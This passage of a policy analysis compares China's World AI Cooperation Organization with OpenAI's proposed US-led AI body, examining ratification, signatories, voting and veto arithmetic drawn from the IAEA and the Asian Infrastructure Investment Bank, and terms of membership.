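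The priorities CCTV listed were also narrower than the program Xi had described at APEC. Capacity building came first, followed by practical cooperation and support for the UN's role. The practical cooperation included matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it. CCTV also mentioned policy consensus and a fairer system of global governance, but not technological standards, which Xi had included. China may still want WAICO to write standards, but if so, it chose not to advertise this while recruiting members.

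Outsiders should eventually be able to check all of this against the agreement's text. Chinese law calls for ratified treaties to be published in the gazette of the legislature's Standing Committee. Once the agreement is in force, the UN Charter also requires UN members to register it with the UN Secretariat, which publishes the treaties it receives.

### Ratification and the state of the organization

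The Standing Committee approved the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision. The text that Xinhua released contains no reservation or declaration. A reservation exempts a country from part of a treaty, so China appears to have accepted the whole agreement, as one would expect from the state that proposed the organization.

Guo explained the decision three days later, saying that ratifying first showed China's "firm commitment to getting the organization up and running". According to the transcript, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026* (2026), he also promised continued efforts to promote WAICO's "physical operation". The phrase is an awkward translation. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Guo speaks of moving ahead with preparing and setting up the organization, and of getting it to operate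 as an actual entity.

It is therefore unclear in what sense WAICO existed in late 2026. According to Guo, Xi had announced in July that the organization "had come into being". But two days after Xi's speech, CCTV called the signing important interim progress and said the agreement laid the foundation for WAICO's formal establishment, which was still to come. CCTV's version is closer to the law, because a treaty organization normally gains legal standing when its treaty takes effect, and in July not even China had ratified the agreement.

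Russia then accepted the treaty on 18 November, so by early December at least two of the 38 founding members had agreed to be bound by it. Whether two are enough depends on the entry-into-force clause. WAICO could legally exist within months if the treaty requires only a handful of ratifications. It would take much longer if half or two-thirds of the signatories must ratify, since many of them would need approval from their parliaments.

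The organization had a host city and a government working to open it. In July, CCTV had reported that China and the other founding members would try to start operations as soon as possible. When a reporter asked for more information about the ratification in November, Guo did not mention a secretary-general, secretariat, staff, budget or date for a first meeting. China may have filled some posts provisionally, since host governments often run a preparatory office before a treaty takes effect, but Guo would have had good reason to mention a functioning secretariat in his answer.

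### Display or commitment?

The July launch can be seen as more display than commitment. When Xi announced a world organization at China's showcase AI conference, with the UN Secretary-General present, the treaty had no legal force. The most concrete offers were Chinese aid projects. Nearly four months later, the government was still promising to make the organization operational, and the details officials had disclosed about the agreement suggested that it would require little of members.

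Chinese officials respond that practical cooperation comes first. In October, Guo called AI a "litmus test" for whether global governance works and invited more countries to join WAICO and promote AI for all "with concrete actions", according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). He was answering a question about a progress report on the 2024 capacity-building plan, just released at a forum in Xiongan. He made the same argument in November when he explained the ratification. On this view, governments that need trained engineers and affordable computing power will judge WAICO by whether they get them, and can wait for the details of the organization's voting rules.

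The training places are a fair answer to the charge that China is offering only words, because they are evidence that it is willing to spend money on AI cooperation. They are a weaker defense of WAICO itself, since China was already running a capacity-building program without it and could expand that program through bilateral agreements. They also don't show that China will let other members decide how the money is spent.

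The complaint about delay is also premature. OpenAI cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, and that agency's statute took effect nine months after states approved it in October 1956. WAICO's agreement was less than five months old in early December 2026. By then, nine more states had signed it, and China and Russia had agreed to be bound by it.

China's ratification is good evidence that it intends to build WAICO. It is much weaker evidence that China would accept outside limits on its own AI development, since China proposed the organization, will host it, and has told prospective members that WAICO won't constrain them unnecessarily. The other founding members have the harder decision of whether an organization in Shanghai justifies paying dues, providing staff and, in many cases, holding a vote in parliament.

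## What leadership would mean in each body

Altman has called for a "US-led" body. Chinese officials avoid describing WAICO as "China-led". In November, Guo Jiakun called China its "initiator and host", Xinhua reports. A government deciding whether to join could not tell from either description how much control the US or China would have. It would need to know who wrote the founding text, where the seat is, who appoints the head, how members' votes are weighted, who pays, who supplies the technical expertise and who can block a decision.

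### Seven parts of leadership

The country that drafts the founding text has an advantage on all the other points, because everyone else has to ask for changes. The host country also gains some influence because it issues visas. In 2025 the United States refused visas to Palestinian officials due at the UN General Assembly in New York, although its agreement with the UN generally obliges it to admit delegates. The head of an organization hires its staff and shapes its agenda. A member that pays a large part of the budget can threaten to stop paying.

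Expertise probably matters more in AI than in most fields. A government without a frontier laboratory or a good testing agency depends on others to learn what a model can do, so whoever does the testing will have a lot of influence over a body that meets to discuss the results.

*An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, by the research group Forethought, distinguishes how an organization distributes votes (equally or by weight) from what it requires for a decision (a majority, a supermajority or unanimity). A large share of the votes gives a member little advantage when decisions must be unanimous, but under a supermajority rule even a fairly small share can give a member a veto. If a decision needs 75% of the votes, for example, any member with more than 25% can block it alone.

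The table applies the seven parts to both designs. "Stated" means the answer comes from the proposal's backers or published accounts of it, and "inferred" means the answer is a conclusion from other evidence.

| Part of leadership | OpenAI's proposed body | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Founding text | Inferred: the United States, starting from its own federal standard | Stated: China proposed the organization. Inferred: China wrote much of the text |
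| Seat | Unknown | Stated: Shanghai |
| Head | Unknown | Method not announced. Inferred: the first head is likely to be Chinese |
| Votes | Unknown | Stated: members are to follow "sovereign equality". Inferred: one vote each |
| Money | Unknown | Dues not announced. Inferred: China pays the most |
| Expertise | Stated: independent experts, and safety institutes linked to CAISI. Inferred: mostly American | Inferred: mostly Chinese |
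| Power to block | Rules unknown. Inferred: Washington could withhold American models anyway | Not announced |

The gaps in the two columns have different causes. Nobody has decided where OpenAI's body would be based or how voting would work. WAICO's founding agreement has rules on such points, but official accounts leave them out. At least some outsiders have seen the text, since Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, cites its second article, on the organization's purposes (Magliveras, 2026). He also writes that the 29 states signed "at the Chinese government's invitation", which is consistent with the inference that China did much of the drafting but doesn't prove it.

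OpenAI has settled on American leadership but, at this early stage, has not chosen the rules that would produce it. Altman's phrase could mean that the United States chairs a committee of equals or that it holds a permanent veto, and these would give it very different amounts of power.

Washington would also have power beyond its formal role under any charter. Most of the best models belong to American companies, and the Commerce Department showed in June that it could restrict foreign access to them by order. If Altman's forum voted to give a country access, Washington could probably still block it.

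American control of the testing would work similarly. In May, Lehane said OpenAI wanted the United States to require evaluations by government researchers so that they could test models in a classified setting, Claims Journal reports. Classified testing may be sensible for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but if the international body relied on it, most foreign members would see only the findings that American officials chose to release.

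China would have a comparable advantage in WAICO. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026) lists all 29 original signatories. Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa and Kazakhstan are among them and have capable engineers, but China is the only signatory whose developers are close to the frontier. Russia has the best claim to be a second supplier. Its deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, said Russia was one of the few countries with its own large language models, and hoped that taking an active part in WAICO would help promote Russian products abroad.

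### How the IAEA chooses its board

Lehane and Altman have both cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. The comparison is useful because the agency's published Statute has answers to most of the questions OpenAI has left open.

All member states belong to the General Conference, which meets once a year. A 35-member Board of Governors does most of the governing. It appoints the director general for a four-year term, with the General Conference's approval. Each country on the Board has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority of those voting, budget decisions need two-thirds, and no country has a veto.

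Under Article VI of the Statute, the General Conference elects 22 members of the Board for two-year terms, using a formula that divides the seats among regions. The outgoing Board designates the rest every year. It must first choose the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including the production of source materials such as uranium. It then adds the most advanced member from any of eight world regions not represented among the ten. In practice this has added three countries, one each from Latin America, Africa, and Southeast Asia and the Pacific, so designated members hold 13 of the 35 seats.

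The designated seats are a compromise between equality and power. A country with a large nuclear industry can expect to stay on the Board indefinitely, while most others must wait their turn to be elected, but a designated member has no more votes than an elected one. The Statute has no formula for deciding which countries are "most advanced", so the Board uses its judgment, and in practice the same countries keep their seats from year to year.

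### American influence at the agency

The United States led the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, and American officials wrote the early drafts of its Statute. They first negotiated with seven allies and other Western states. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined the talks before the text was final, and a conference of 81 countries approved it in New York in October 1956. The US government became the Statute's depositary. The agency's first director general was Sterling Cole, a Republican congressman from New York who had chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy.

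Much of this influence was temporary. The agency's seat is in Vienna, and the five directors general after Cole came from Sweden, Egypt, Japan and Argentina. The influence that comes from American money and expertise has lasted longer. The United States is assessed for about a quarter of the regular budget and has been the largest voluntary donor. Its national laboratories help train the agency's inspectors.

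The United States has used its money as leverage when it lost a vote. In September 1982 the IAEA's General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The American delegation walked out, and Washington suspended its participation and payments until early 1983, when it was satisfied that Israel was still a full member. The pressure worked, but any large contributor could have applied it, and its strength depends on budget shares that can change. The IAEA bases its dues on the UN's scale of assessments, in which China's share for 2025 to 2027 is 20% and the United States' is 22%.

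The People's Republic of China stayed out of the agency for its first 26 years. The government in Taiwan held China's place until December 1971, when the Board recognized Beijing as China's only legitimate representative, but Beijing did not take up membership until January 1984. That same year, the Board designated China for one of the seats for advanced states, giving it a permanent place among the leading nuclear states. The Statute then allowed for only nine of these seats, so the General Conference approved an amendment adding a tenth to make room for another country.

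### Applying the "most advanced" rule to AI

If the founders of a global AI body copied Article VI and replaced "atomic energy" with "artificial intelligence", the outgoing board would have to name the ten members most advanced in AI. The United States would come first. China would come second on almost any reasonable measure, because it has the second-largest share of the computing power in leading AI supercomputers and its developers are the nearest rivals to the American ones. The board would therefore have to include China.

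China would therefore hold a seat by right for as long as it belonged to the body, without needing to win an election or be invited by the United States. Like the United States, it would have one vote out of 35. Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Canada might well be among the ten too, so the United States would often have allies to vote with it. But it would need to persuade them each time, along with many of the elected members.

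A seat by right does not come with a veto, and China has lost votes on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In June 2025, the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, over the opposition of China and Russia. An AI board with the same rules could outvote either China or the United States.

The rule would also need a way to start, because a new organization has no outgoing board to apply it. At the nuclear agency, a preparatory commission of 18 governments designated the first advanced members. Whoever chose the equivalent commission for AI would have power for a year or so. If the commission consisted only of American allies, they could write the first work program and appoint the first head before China joined. But they could not easily keep China off the board afterward without abandoning the rule.

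"Led by the United States" and "like the IAEA" therefore conflict. Under the IAEA's rules, China would have the same legal position as the United States. Giving the United States a legal privilege, such as a permanent chair or a larger vote, would depart from the IAEA model on the point that mattered most to China, the new body's second-strongest member.

OpenAI could reasonably reply that leadership doesn't require legal privilege. The United States proposed the nuclear agency, drafted its Statute, supplied its first head and paid more than anyone else, and few historians would object to calling the founding American-led. On that reading, Altman wants Washington to do the same for AI: convene the talks, supply money and expertise, and then accept equal votes. This is the best way to reconcile his two descriptions. OpenAI's executives could easily endorse it but haven't, and the July post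 about a framework built on democratic values suggests that they want Washington to do more than convene the talks.

Altman's other precedents, from aviation and finance, don't settle the matter either. The UN's civil aviation agency gives each country on its governing council one vote. In finance, the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments as well as helping to set standards for them, is legally much closer to an American-led organization. The United States has about 16.5% of the Fund's votes, and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone.

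### How a minority share becomes a veto

China took the same approach with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which lends money for projects such as railways and power grids. Xi Jinping proposed the bank in October 2013, and 57 countries became founding members. It opened in Beijing in January 2016 and now has about 110 members, including Britain, Germany, France and India. The United States and Japan have never joined.

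A member's votes depend mainly on its shares, which the bank allocates largely according to the size of members' economies. All members also get an equal number of basic votes, which slightly favors small countries, and founding members get a few extra. China has the largest share of the votes, at about 26.5%, followed by India with about 7.6% and Russia with about 6%.

For the most important decisions, the bank's charter requires a "super majority": two-thirds of the governors, who represent one member each, holding at least 75% of the total votes. If China opposes a decision, the most that everyone else can gather is

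100% − 26.5% = 73.5%,

which is 1.5 points too few. So China can defeat a proposal that all the other members support, although it holds barely more than a quarter of the votes. It cannot pass one by itself, because it would still need the votes of many other members and about 73 other governors.

China can also use its veto to help keep it. If China's votes stay constant, the other members would need about 8% more votes to bring its share down from 26.5% to 25%. They could get these by buying new shares, but increasing the bank's capital requires a super majority, as does amending the charter, so China can block both. In 2015 Chinese officials said that they were not seeking a veto and that China's share might shrink as more countries joined. Membership has nearly doubled since then, but China still has the veto.

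Electing the president also requires a super-majority, so no candidate can win without China's consent. The bank's first president, Jin Liqun, and his successor, Zou Jiayi, who took over in January 2026, are both Chinese.

This doesn't mean that Beijing directs the bank's daily work. Ordinary decisions need only a majority of the votes cast, and India has been one of the largest borrowers despite its border dispute with China. But in 2023 Canada suspended its participation after the bank's Canadian communications director resigned and said that Communist Party members dominated it. The bank rejected the accusation.

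### What the bank's rules would mean for WAICO

WAICO probably doesn't use the bank's system. Banks weight votes because some members put in much more capital than others, and WAICO is not a bank. Xinhua reported in July that members would follow sovereign equality, mutual respect and consultation, which fits one vote per country better than votes weighted by wealth. China's economy is larger than those of the other 37 founding members combined, so weighting votes by economic size alone would have given it an outright majority and left governments such as Brazil's and Indonesia's with little reason to sign.

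If each of WAICO's 38 founding members has one vote, China has 2.6% of the votes. Under a 75% rule, a proposal would need 29 votes, so China would need nine allies to block it. It could probably find them on most subjects, given which countries have signed. If WAICO decides by consensus instead, any member, including China, can block a proposal.

Consensus would suit a host that wants to avoid unwelcome decisions more than it wants to force through its own. It would also suit small members that worry about China. No country could easily dominate an organization with this rule, but its members would struggle to agree on anything demanding.

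The same arithmetic shows how much the choice of voting weights would matter in OpenAI's body. If votes followed each country's share of the leading AI supercomputers, the United States would have about 75% and China 15%. The United States could then win every simple-majority vote alone, while China alone could block a vote only if the threshold were above 85%. Nobody has proposed such a rule, and few governments would accept it, but it is a starting point for working out the worst case of a "US-led" body.

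### The mediation organization in Hong Kong

China's more recent International Organization for Mediation is a closer precedent for WAICO, because it is a small treaty body that provides a service rather than loans. It mediates disputes between states and some disputes involving companies, helping the parties reach a voluntary settlement. Its seat is in Hong Kong, where a preparatory office had been working since February 2023. Wang Yi attended the signing there on 30 May 2025, when 33 countries signed the convention. They included Belarus, Cambodia, Cuba, Indonesia, Laos, Pakistan and Serbia, which all also signed the WAICO agreement on the first day.

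The convention needed only three ratifications and took effect on 29 August 2025, three months after the ceremony. The organization opened in October with Teresa Cheng, a former justice secretary of Hong Kong, as its first secretary-general. A low threshold favors the country that proposed the organization, because that country can start work with two partners while the other signatories are still consulting their parliaments. By the time others join, the organization already has a headquarters, a leader and working practices.

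WAICO has been slower, since China took almost four months to ratify. If the WAICO agreement requires three ratifications, as the mediation convention does, China and Russia would need only one more state. But the two treaties could easily differ, and the convention is only weak evidence of what Chinese negotiators find convenient.

The evidence about the first head is somewhat stronger. The bank and the mediation organization were both Chinese initiatives, and both began on Chinese territory with a Chinese citizen as head, so WAICO may well do the same. But these are only two cases, and China has an obvious reason to choose a foreigner this time, because a respected figure from Brazil or Kenya would help answer the charge that WAICO is a Chinese organization with foreign members.

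### "Extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefit"

China usually answers questions about control with a six-character Chinese formula that literally means discussing together, building together and sharing together. Chinese officials made it the motto of the Belt and Road program, and the official English version is "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefit". According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the WAICO agreement upholds this formula. CGTN (2026) also presented the planned organization in June as an example of this style of global governance.

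Each part of the formula is a promise to members. Consultation means that China will hear their views before a decision, and joint contribution means that they will help build projects as well as receive them. Shared benefit means that training, computing power or models should reach all members. A poor country that has had little say in AI so far could reasonably find this attractive.

The formula doesn't settle who decides when members have consulted and still disagree. It is compatible with equal votes, weighted votes or a Chinese veto. The principle of sovereign equality doesn't settle this either. The UN Charter bases the organization on the sovereign equality of all its members but gives five of them a veto in the Security Council.

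"Joint contribution" is also hard to judge without a budget. China has offered a great deal itself. Besides the training places, Xi promised centers for AI cooperation with regional groups including ASEAN and the African Union, and said China would provide its Mazu weather-warning system to 30 countries, Caixin Global reports. These are Chinese programs, so Chinese officials can decide who benefits without a vote in WAICO. A summary of a Chinese research institute's analysis, *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, also mentions a dedicated fund for training and computing infrastructure in developing countries. The official accounts of the agreement don't mention this fund, but if it exists, its spending rules could matter more to many members than the rules for electing a chair.

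### Can an initiator and host not lead?

Guo accurately called China an initiator and host, which describes two parts of leadership and leaves the others open. A country can start and host an organization without running it, so a headquarters in Shanghai is poor evidence of Chinese control. The New Development Bank is based there, but its five founders, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, began with equal votes and no vetoes. Its first president was Indian, and the next two were Brazilian.

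That bank, however, had five founders with some influence, and India had promoted the idea. China alone initiated WAICO. It chose the subject, proposed the city and invited the signatories, and it will probably supply most of the expertise and money. Even the summary of the institute's analysis, which is favorable to Beijing, describes the approach built around WAICO as "PRC-led". The wording may be the English summarizer's, but it fits what has happened so far.

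China leads WAICO in the same sense that the United States led the founding of the nuclear agency. Whether it also has a lasting legal advantage depends on the rules for voting, vetoes and choosing the head. If members have equal votes and can elect a secretary-general whom Beijing did not pick, China would dominate WAICO less than OpenAI's phrase "US-led" suggests the United States would dominate the body OpenAI proposes. If the rules resemble those of the infrastructure bank, China would have more power than the word "host" implies.

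## Who could join each body and on what terms

Altman's forum would provide AI to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted by SiliconANGLE. A country that broke the rules could presumably lose access. China has invited all countries to join WAICO and has announced no conditions on how they build or use AI. Altman's terms could give a government a reason to change its behavior, which an open invitation can't do. But China's terms are easier to accept, and 38 countries had signed the WAICO agreement by early November 2026.

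### What members would owe

WAICO's members seem to have very few obligations. CCTV says joining brings no "unnecessary" limits on national AI development. According to Yicai, members would build capacity through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research. A government can do all of this without opening a laboratory to outsiders or withholding a model. Members will probably have to pay dues and grant WAICO's staff some legal immunities, as is routine in treaty organizations.

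OpenAI's proposal depends much more on its rules, which nobody has written. If they follow OpenAI's plans for American law, they would cover safety frameworks, incident reports and audits. Such rules make sense for a country with frontier developers, but Zambia, for example, has none, so its government could comply without doing anything. For most countries, the rules that mattered would probably concern their use of American models, such as requirements to prevent theft, distillation or resale to a country outside the forum.

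Access would be worth most as an incentive to countries with no advanced models of their own, whose compliance matters least for frontier safety. Countries that host large data centers are a partial exception, because a developer could train or run a dangerous model there. Access would be worth much less to China, the country OpenAI most needs to persuade, because China already has strong models.

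### Who has signed the WAICO agreement

Public sources name 37 of the 38 signatories. The first column of dates below comes from the list in Rossiyskaya Gazeta, and the second from Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

| Region | Signed 16 July 2026 | Signed 30–31 July 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 15 |
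| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | 4 |

The Russian newspaper doesn't specify which of the two Congos signed. An official of China's economic planning agency said at a press conference on 3 November that 38 countries had joined, according to the technology site ITHome (*我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入*, 2026).

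The list also confirms that China was one of the original 29. The list matches the Reuters count of 12 Asian and 10 African founders, relayed in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), only if China is one of the 12. Reuters left out the twenty-ninth country, Nicaragua.

African countries made up about a third of the treaty's original signatories, although fewer than one in five of Africa's 54 countries signed on 16 July. South Africa, Algeria, Ethiopia and Kenya signed, but Nigeria and Egypt, two of the continent's largest economies, did not. Few African countries may have taken part in the conference that followed, since a government can sign a treaty through one minister or ambassador without sending a delegation to a trade fair.

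### Who has not signed

No G7 country or European Union member has signed, nor have India, South Korea, Singapore or Australia. Oman is the only Gulf Cooperation Council member listed. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which have spent far more on AI, are not. One of these missing countries could in theory be the unnamed thirty-eighth signatory, but China would very likely have publicized a signature from India or Saudi Arabia.

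Membership so far follows China's existing ties. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian security group that China helped found, had ten members in 2025, and all except India have signed. Seven of the 11 countries in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, have also signed. The signatories make up a fifth of the UN's members but have roughly two-fifths of the world's people, mainly because of China.

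WAICO's members have a much smaller share of the technology. The companies that make the most advanced chips, and the memory and manufacturing equipment they require, are mainly in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United States. WAICO could train engineers from Lesotho or Laos without help from any of these economies, but it would find it harder to supply them with computing power. Unless some of these economies join, members will depend heavily on what China can make and is willing to share.

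According to TNW, no government had formally announced before the July signing that it would join. Countries that are absent have not necessarily refused to join. Some may want to see the organization working first, or to know what it will cost them.

### What governments have said about joining

Governments that have explained why they joined mostly cite development. Ethiopia's innovation ministry said membership reflected the country's "growing commitment to artificial intelligence, digital transformation and international technology cooperation", according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). The ministry repeated WAICO's official purpose but did not name any program that Ethiopia expects to receive.

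Caixin Global reports that at the Shanghai conference, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for practical results, such as wider access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries, and said AI should be a bridge and not a geopolitical divide. WAICO's members can judge for themselves whether it delivers such results, and training courses alone would not be enough.

The Russian government was motivated partly by the hope of selling Russian AI abroad. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko also told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that Russia wanted transparent rules for "extraterritorial" technologies, presumably meaning technologies that people in one country rely on but companies in another control. Many governments that buy American software share this concern, though they would have the same reason to worry about Chinese software.

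Thailand is working with China on AI but is not among the named signatories. Its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke in Shanghai about using AI against online fraud and human trafficking, and welcomed China's participation in a Thai platform for sharing intelligence across borders. TNW reports that an Asian diplomat told Reuters China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia through capacity building, and that it "portrays itself" as speaking for countries left behind in AI.

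### Countries that belong to both camps

Kazakhstan has joined organizations on both sides. Tanner and colleagues report that it became a partner in Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain coalition, at a summit in Washington on 25–26 June 2026. Three weeks later its deputy prime minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. President Tokayev then proposed a "digital bridge" with China. He told the conference that governing AI had to cover everything from semiconductors to ethics and offered a chance to move beyond zero-sum competition.

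Kazakhstan can take part in both Pax Silica and WAICO because neither commitment is exclusive. The Pax Silica declaration isn't binding, and CCTV had said that WAICO's members would remain free to cooperate with third parties. Kazakhstan also has minerals that both the United States and China want, and long borders with Russia and China, so it has good reason to stay on good terms with all three.

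By late November, still only one of the 37 named WAICO signatories had joined Pax Silica, so its example is a weak basis for predicting what others will do. India, South Korea, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had all joined Pax Silica but not WAICO. Other governments have kept looser ties with both sides. Brazil and Kenya were guests at the G7 summit in June, where Altman's forum came up, and both signed the WAICO agreement a month later.

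A US-led body that supplied advanced models might make it harder for countries to belong to both organizations. The US government would want to know who else could reach the computers running the models, and might ask members to keep Chinese equipment and engineers away from them. It had already pressed the Emirati company G42 to remove Chinese equipment, and G42 agreed to do so before Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in it in 2024. If Altman's rules included a similar condition, Kazakhstan could probably still attend WAICO's meetings, but it might have to choose between American and Chinese technology for its data centers.

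### The American order of June 2026

In June the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's latest models, and Anthropic had to withdraw both. SiliconANGLE reported on 2 July that Fable 5 had returned that week, but did not mention a return for Mythos 5.

This is a serious problem for the promise of access. Nothing in the report suggests that Anthropic's foreign customers had broken a rule. They lost the models because the US government changed its decision about who should have them, and following an international forum's rules would not have protected them. A hospital or bank that had built its systems on Fable 5 would have had to find a replacement, perhaps within days. Altman's article appeared on 1 July, the same week that Fable 5 became available again.

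Tanner and colleagues cite an essay published that day by one of them, Cameron Kerry, whose title calls the order an "embargo" that "scorches" the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. Governments' behavior suggests less damage. Ten new partners joined Pax Silica at the June summit, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, and 34 countries signed a joint statement on AI with the United States. The order evidently did not persuade them that American promises on AI were worthless, although most had probably decided before the order and none gave up anything by signing.

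OpenAI could argue that the episode is a reason to create the forum. If governments agreed in advance on which models are too dangerous to share and what safeguards a country needs, Washington would have less cause to issue sudden orders. The arrangement would work only if the United States accepted limits on its power to cut off members that had kept the rules, and OpenAI has not asked for such limits.

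Even a formal promise might not hold. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for 30 years to India's Tarapur nuclear power station. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and four years later Congress barred such exports to countries that had not opened all their nuclear sites to inspection. India argued that the 1963 agreement did not require it to open all its sites. In 1982 the two governments settled the dispute by having France take over the supply. The United States had a strong reason to change its policy, but a country considering Altman's offer would notice that a domestic law had overridden a long-term agreement.

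A government that has downloaded one of China's open-weight models can keep running it whatever Beijing or Washington decides later. Caixin Global reports that in Shanghai, Guterres praised China's open-source development and called openness essential for accessibility. But Chinese developers could stop publishing new models, and a country that wanted the latest ones would then be as dependent as Anthropic's customers were in June. WAICO's known terms do not oblige China to keep publishing. Running a large model also requires computing power, which a download doesn't provide.

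Altman's offer would be more credible if it included a minimum notice period, or let members keep the models they already used while Washington restricted newer ones. Developers would dislike the second option, because they may discover a dangerous flaw in a model only after releasing it. Notice would be easier to grant, and would at least give a hospital or bank time to switch.

### What China would get as a member

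Lehane said in May that China could "potentially participate" in a US-led body, which leaves the terms of membership almost entirely open. At the least, Chinese officials would attend meetings but take no part in decisions. China accepted these terms in 2013 when it became an observer at the Arctic Council, whose members are the eight countries with Arctic territory. China has no Arctic territory, so it could not expect full membership there. Observer status would be much harder to justify in AI, where China is the second most powerful country.

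The nuclear agency's rules would give China a vote, which would make it a member in the ordinary sense. But a vote wouldn't necessarily bring technology. Altman's word "technology" most naturally means AI models, not chips, whose export the US controls separately and which he doesn't mention in his formula. Even access to models would require changes on both sides. OpenAI has not offered ChatGPT in mainland China, and Chinese rules require companies to register chatbots with regulators before offering them to the public. If China joined, followed the rules and still received neither chips nor models, it could fairly say that Altman's bargain did not apply to it.

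Inspection would be the most demanding term of membership, and the nuclear agency is a limited model for it because joining the agency does not in itself oblige a country to open its nuclear sites. Most inspections are required by a separate treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only for countries without nuclear weapons. China, one of the five nuclear-armed states that the treaty recognizes, lets the agency inspect only the civilian sites it has chosen to offer. The United States also opens its civilian sites voluntarily.

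An AI body that copied this arrangement would inspect every country except those with the most advanced laboratories. China and the United States might both find that attractive, but the body would then have little oversight of frontier models. If the founders wanted inspectors in Chinese laboratories, they would almost certainly have to admit them to American ones too, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would then be inspected by a body in which China had a vote.

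So the easiest terms for China to accept are also the least useful for safety. Including China in the discussions would still have some value, since officials could compare test results and agree on what counts as a serious incident. But China would gain much less, and face much less discipline, than Altman's formula implies.

### Companies as members

Altman's formula applies to companies as well as countries, while WAICO is an organization of governments. CCTV's summary includes businesses in WAICO's work through industrial cooperation but does not describe them as members.

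Companies already sit beside governments in some international bodies. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, helped launch a commission of about 44 people on AI and development. Tanner and colleagues report that it includes the leaders of Rwanda, Kazakhstan and Togo as well as executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Such a commission can only advise. Companies also pay to take part in the Union's own technical work and help write standards, but only governments vote at the conferences that revise its treaties.

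Companies have occasionally had more power. Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, began in 1964 with two linked agreements. Governments signed one, and each government or its chosen telecommunications operator signed the other. The United States chose Comsat, a private company that started with about 61% of the ownership and votes. Other members disliked this, and agreements that took effect in 1973 reduced American control. China joined in 1977. Intelsat shows that a US-led organization with a powerful company inside it can work, but that its partners may insist on changing the terms.

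Altman wants his forum to act as a check on AI laboratories. If those laboratories had votes, they would help supervise themselves, and they would have a stake in who got access because every new member could be a customer. Giving companies duties and a right to be heard, but no vote, would avoid most of these conflicts of interest. Governments would still depend on companies for information about their models, and a company can greatly influence a decision by choosing what to disclose.

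Read literally, the "nations and companies" formula would let a Chinese developer such as Alibaba or DeepSeek qualify by following the rules, even if China stayed out. Beijing could easily forbid that, and Washington might object too. If Chinese companies could not join without their government, company membership would in practice be limited to companies from the United States and friendly countries.

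### Taiwan

Taiwan is a difficult case for both bodies because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China claims it as a province. WAICO is very unlikely to admit it as a state. None of the 37 named signatories has diplomatic relations with Taipei, so Taiwan would have no obvious sponsor among them.

China might offer Taiwan terms similar to those at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. In 2015, China rejected Taiwan's application to be a founding member of the bank. The next year, the bank's president, Jin Liqun, said that Taiwan would have to apply through China's finance ministry. Taiwan's government refused, because that would have meant accepting Beijing's authority. The bank's charter has such a procedure for applicants that are not sovereign, and Hong Kong later joined under it.

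Washington would want Taiwan's chip industry involved in a US-led body, but China would not join an organization that treated Taiwan as a state. The United States has found a partial way around this in Pax Silica. Tanner and colleagues report that Taiwan endorsed the coalition's principles in June through a separate joint statement, without becoming a signatory. But China isn't in Pax Silica, so this arrangement has never had to satisfy Beijing.

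APEC is a better precedent, because China, the United States and Taiwan all belong to it. Its members are called "economies" rather than states, and Taiwan takes part as "Chinese Taipei". A forum for testing standards could adopt that wording fairly easily. Adopting it would be harder for a treaty organization modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, where Taiwan lost its place to Beijing in 1971. The agency still inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites, under arrangements that involve the United States. An AI body could inspect Taiwan's chip factories and data centers in the same way, but Taiwan would be subject to rules on which it had no vote.

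## What each body would do and how it could check compliance

OpenAI's body would mostly oversee the few laboratories that build frontier models. WAICO would mostly help the many countries without one. According to Xinhua, WAICO's first priority would be capacity building, and it would also help members apply AI across their economies, encourage them to develop open-source AI together, and support the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on technology.

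In the table, "not announced" means that official accounts of the WAICO agreement don't mention the task. The agreement's provisions on WAICO's functions may still allow it.

| Task | OpenAI's proposed body | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
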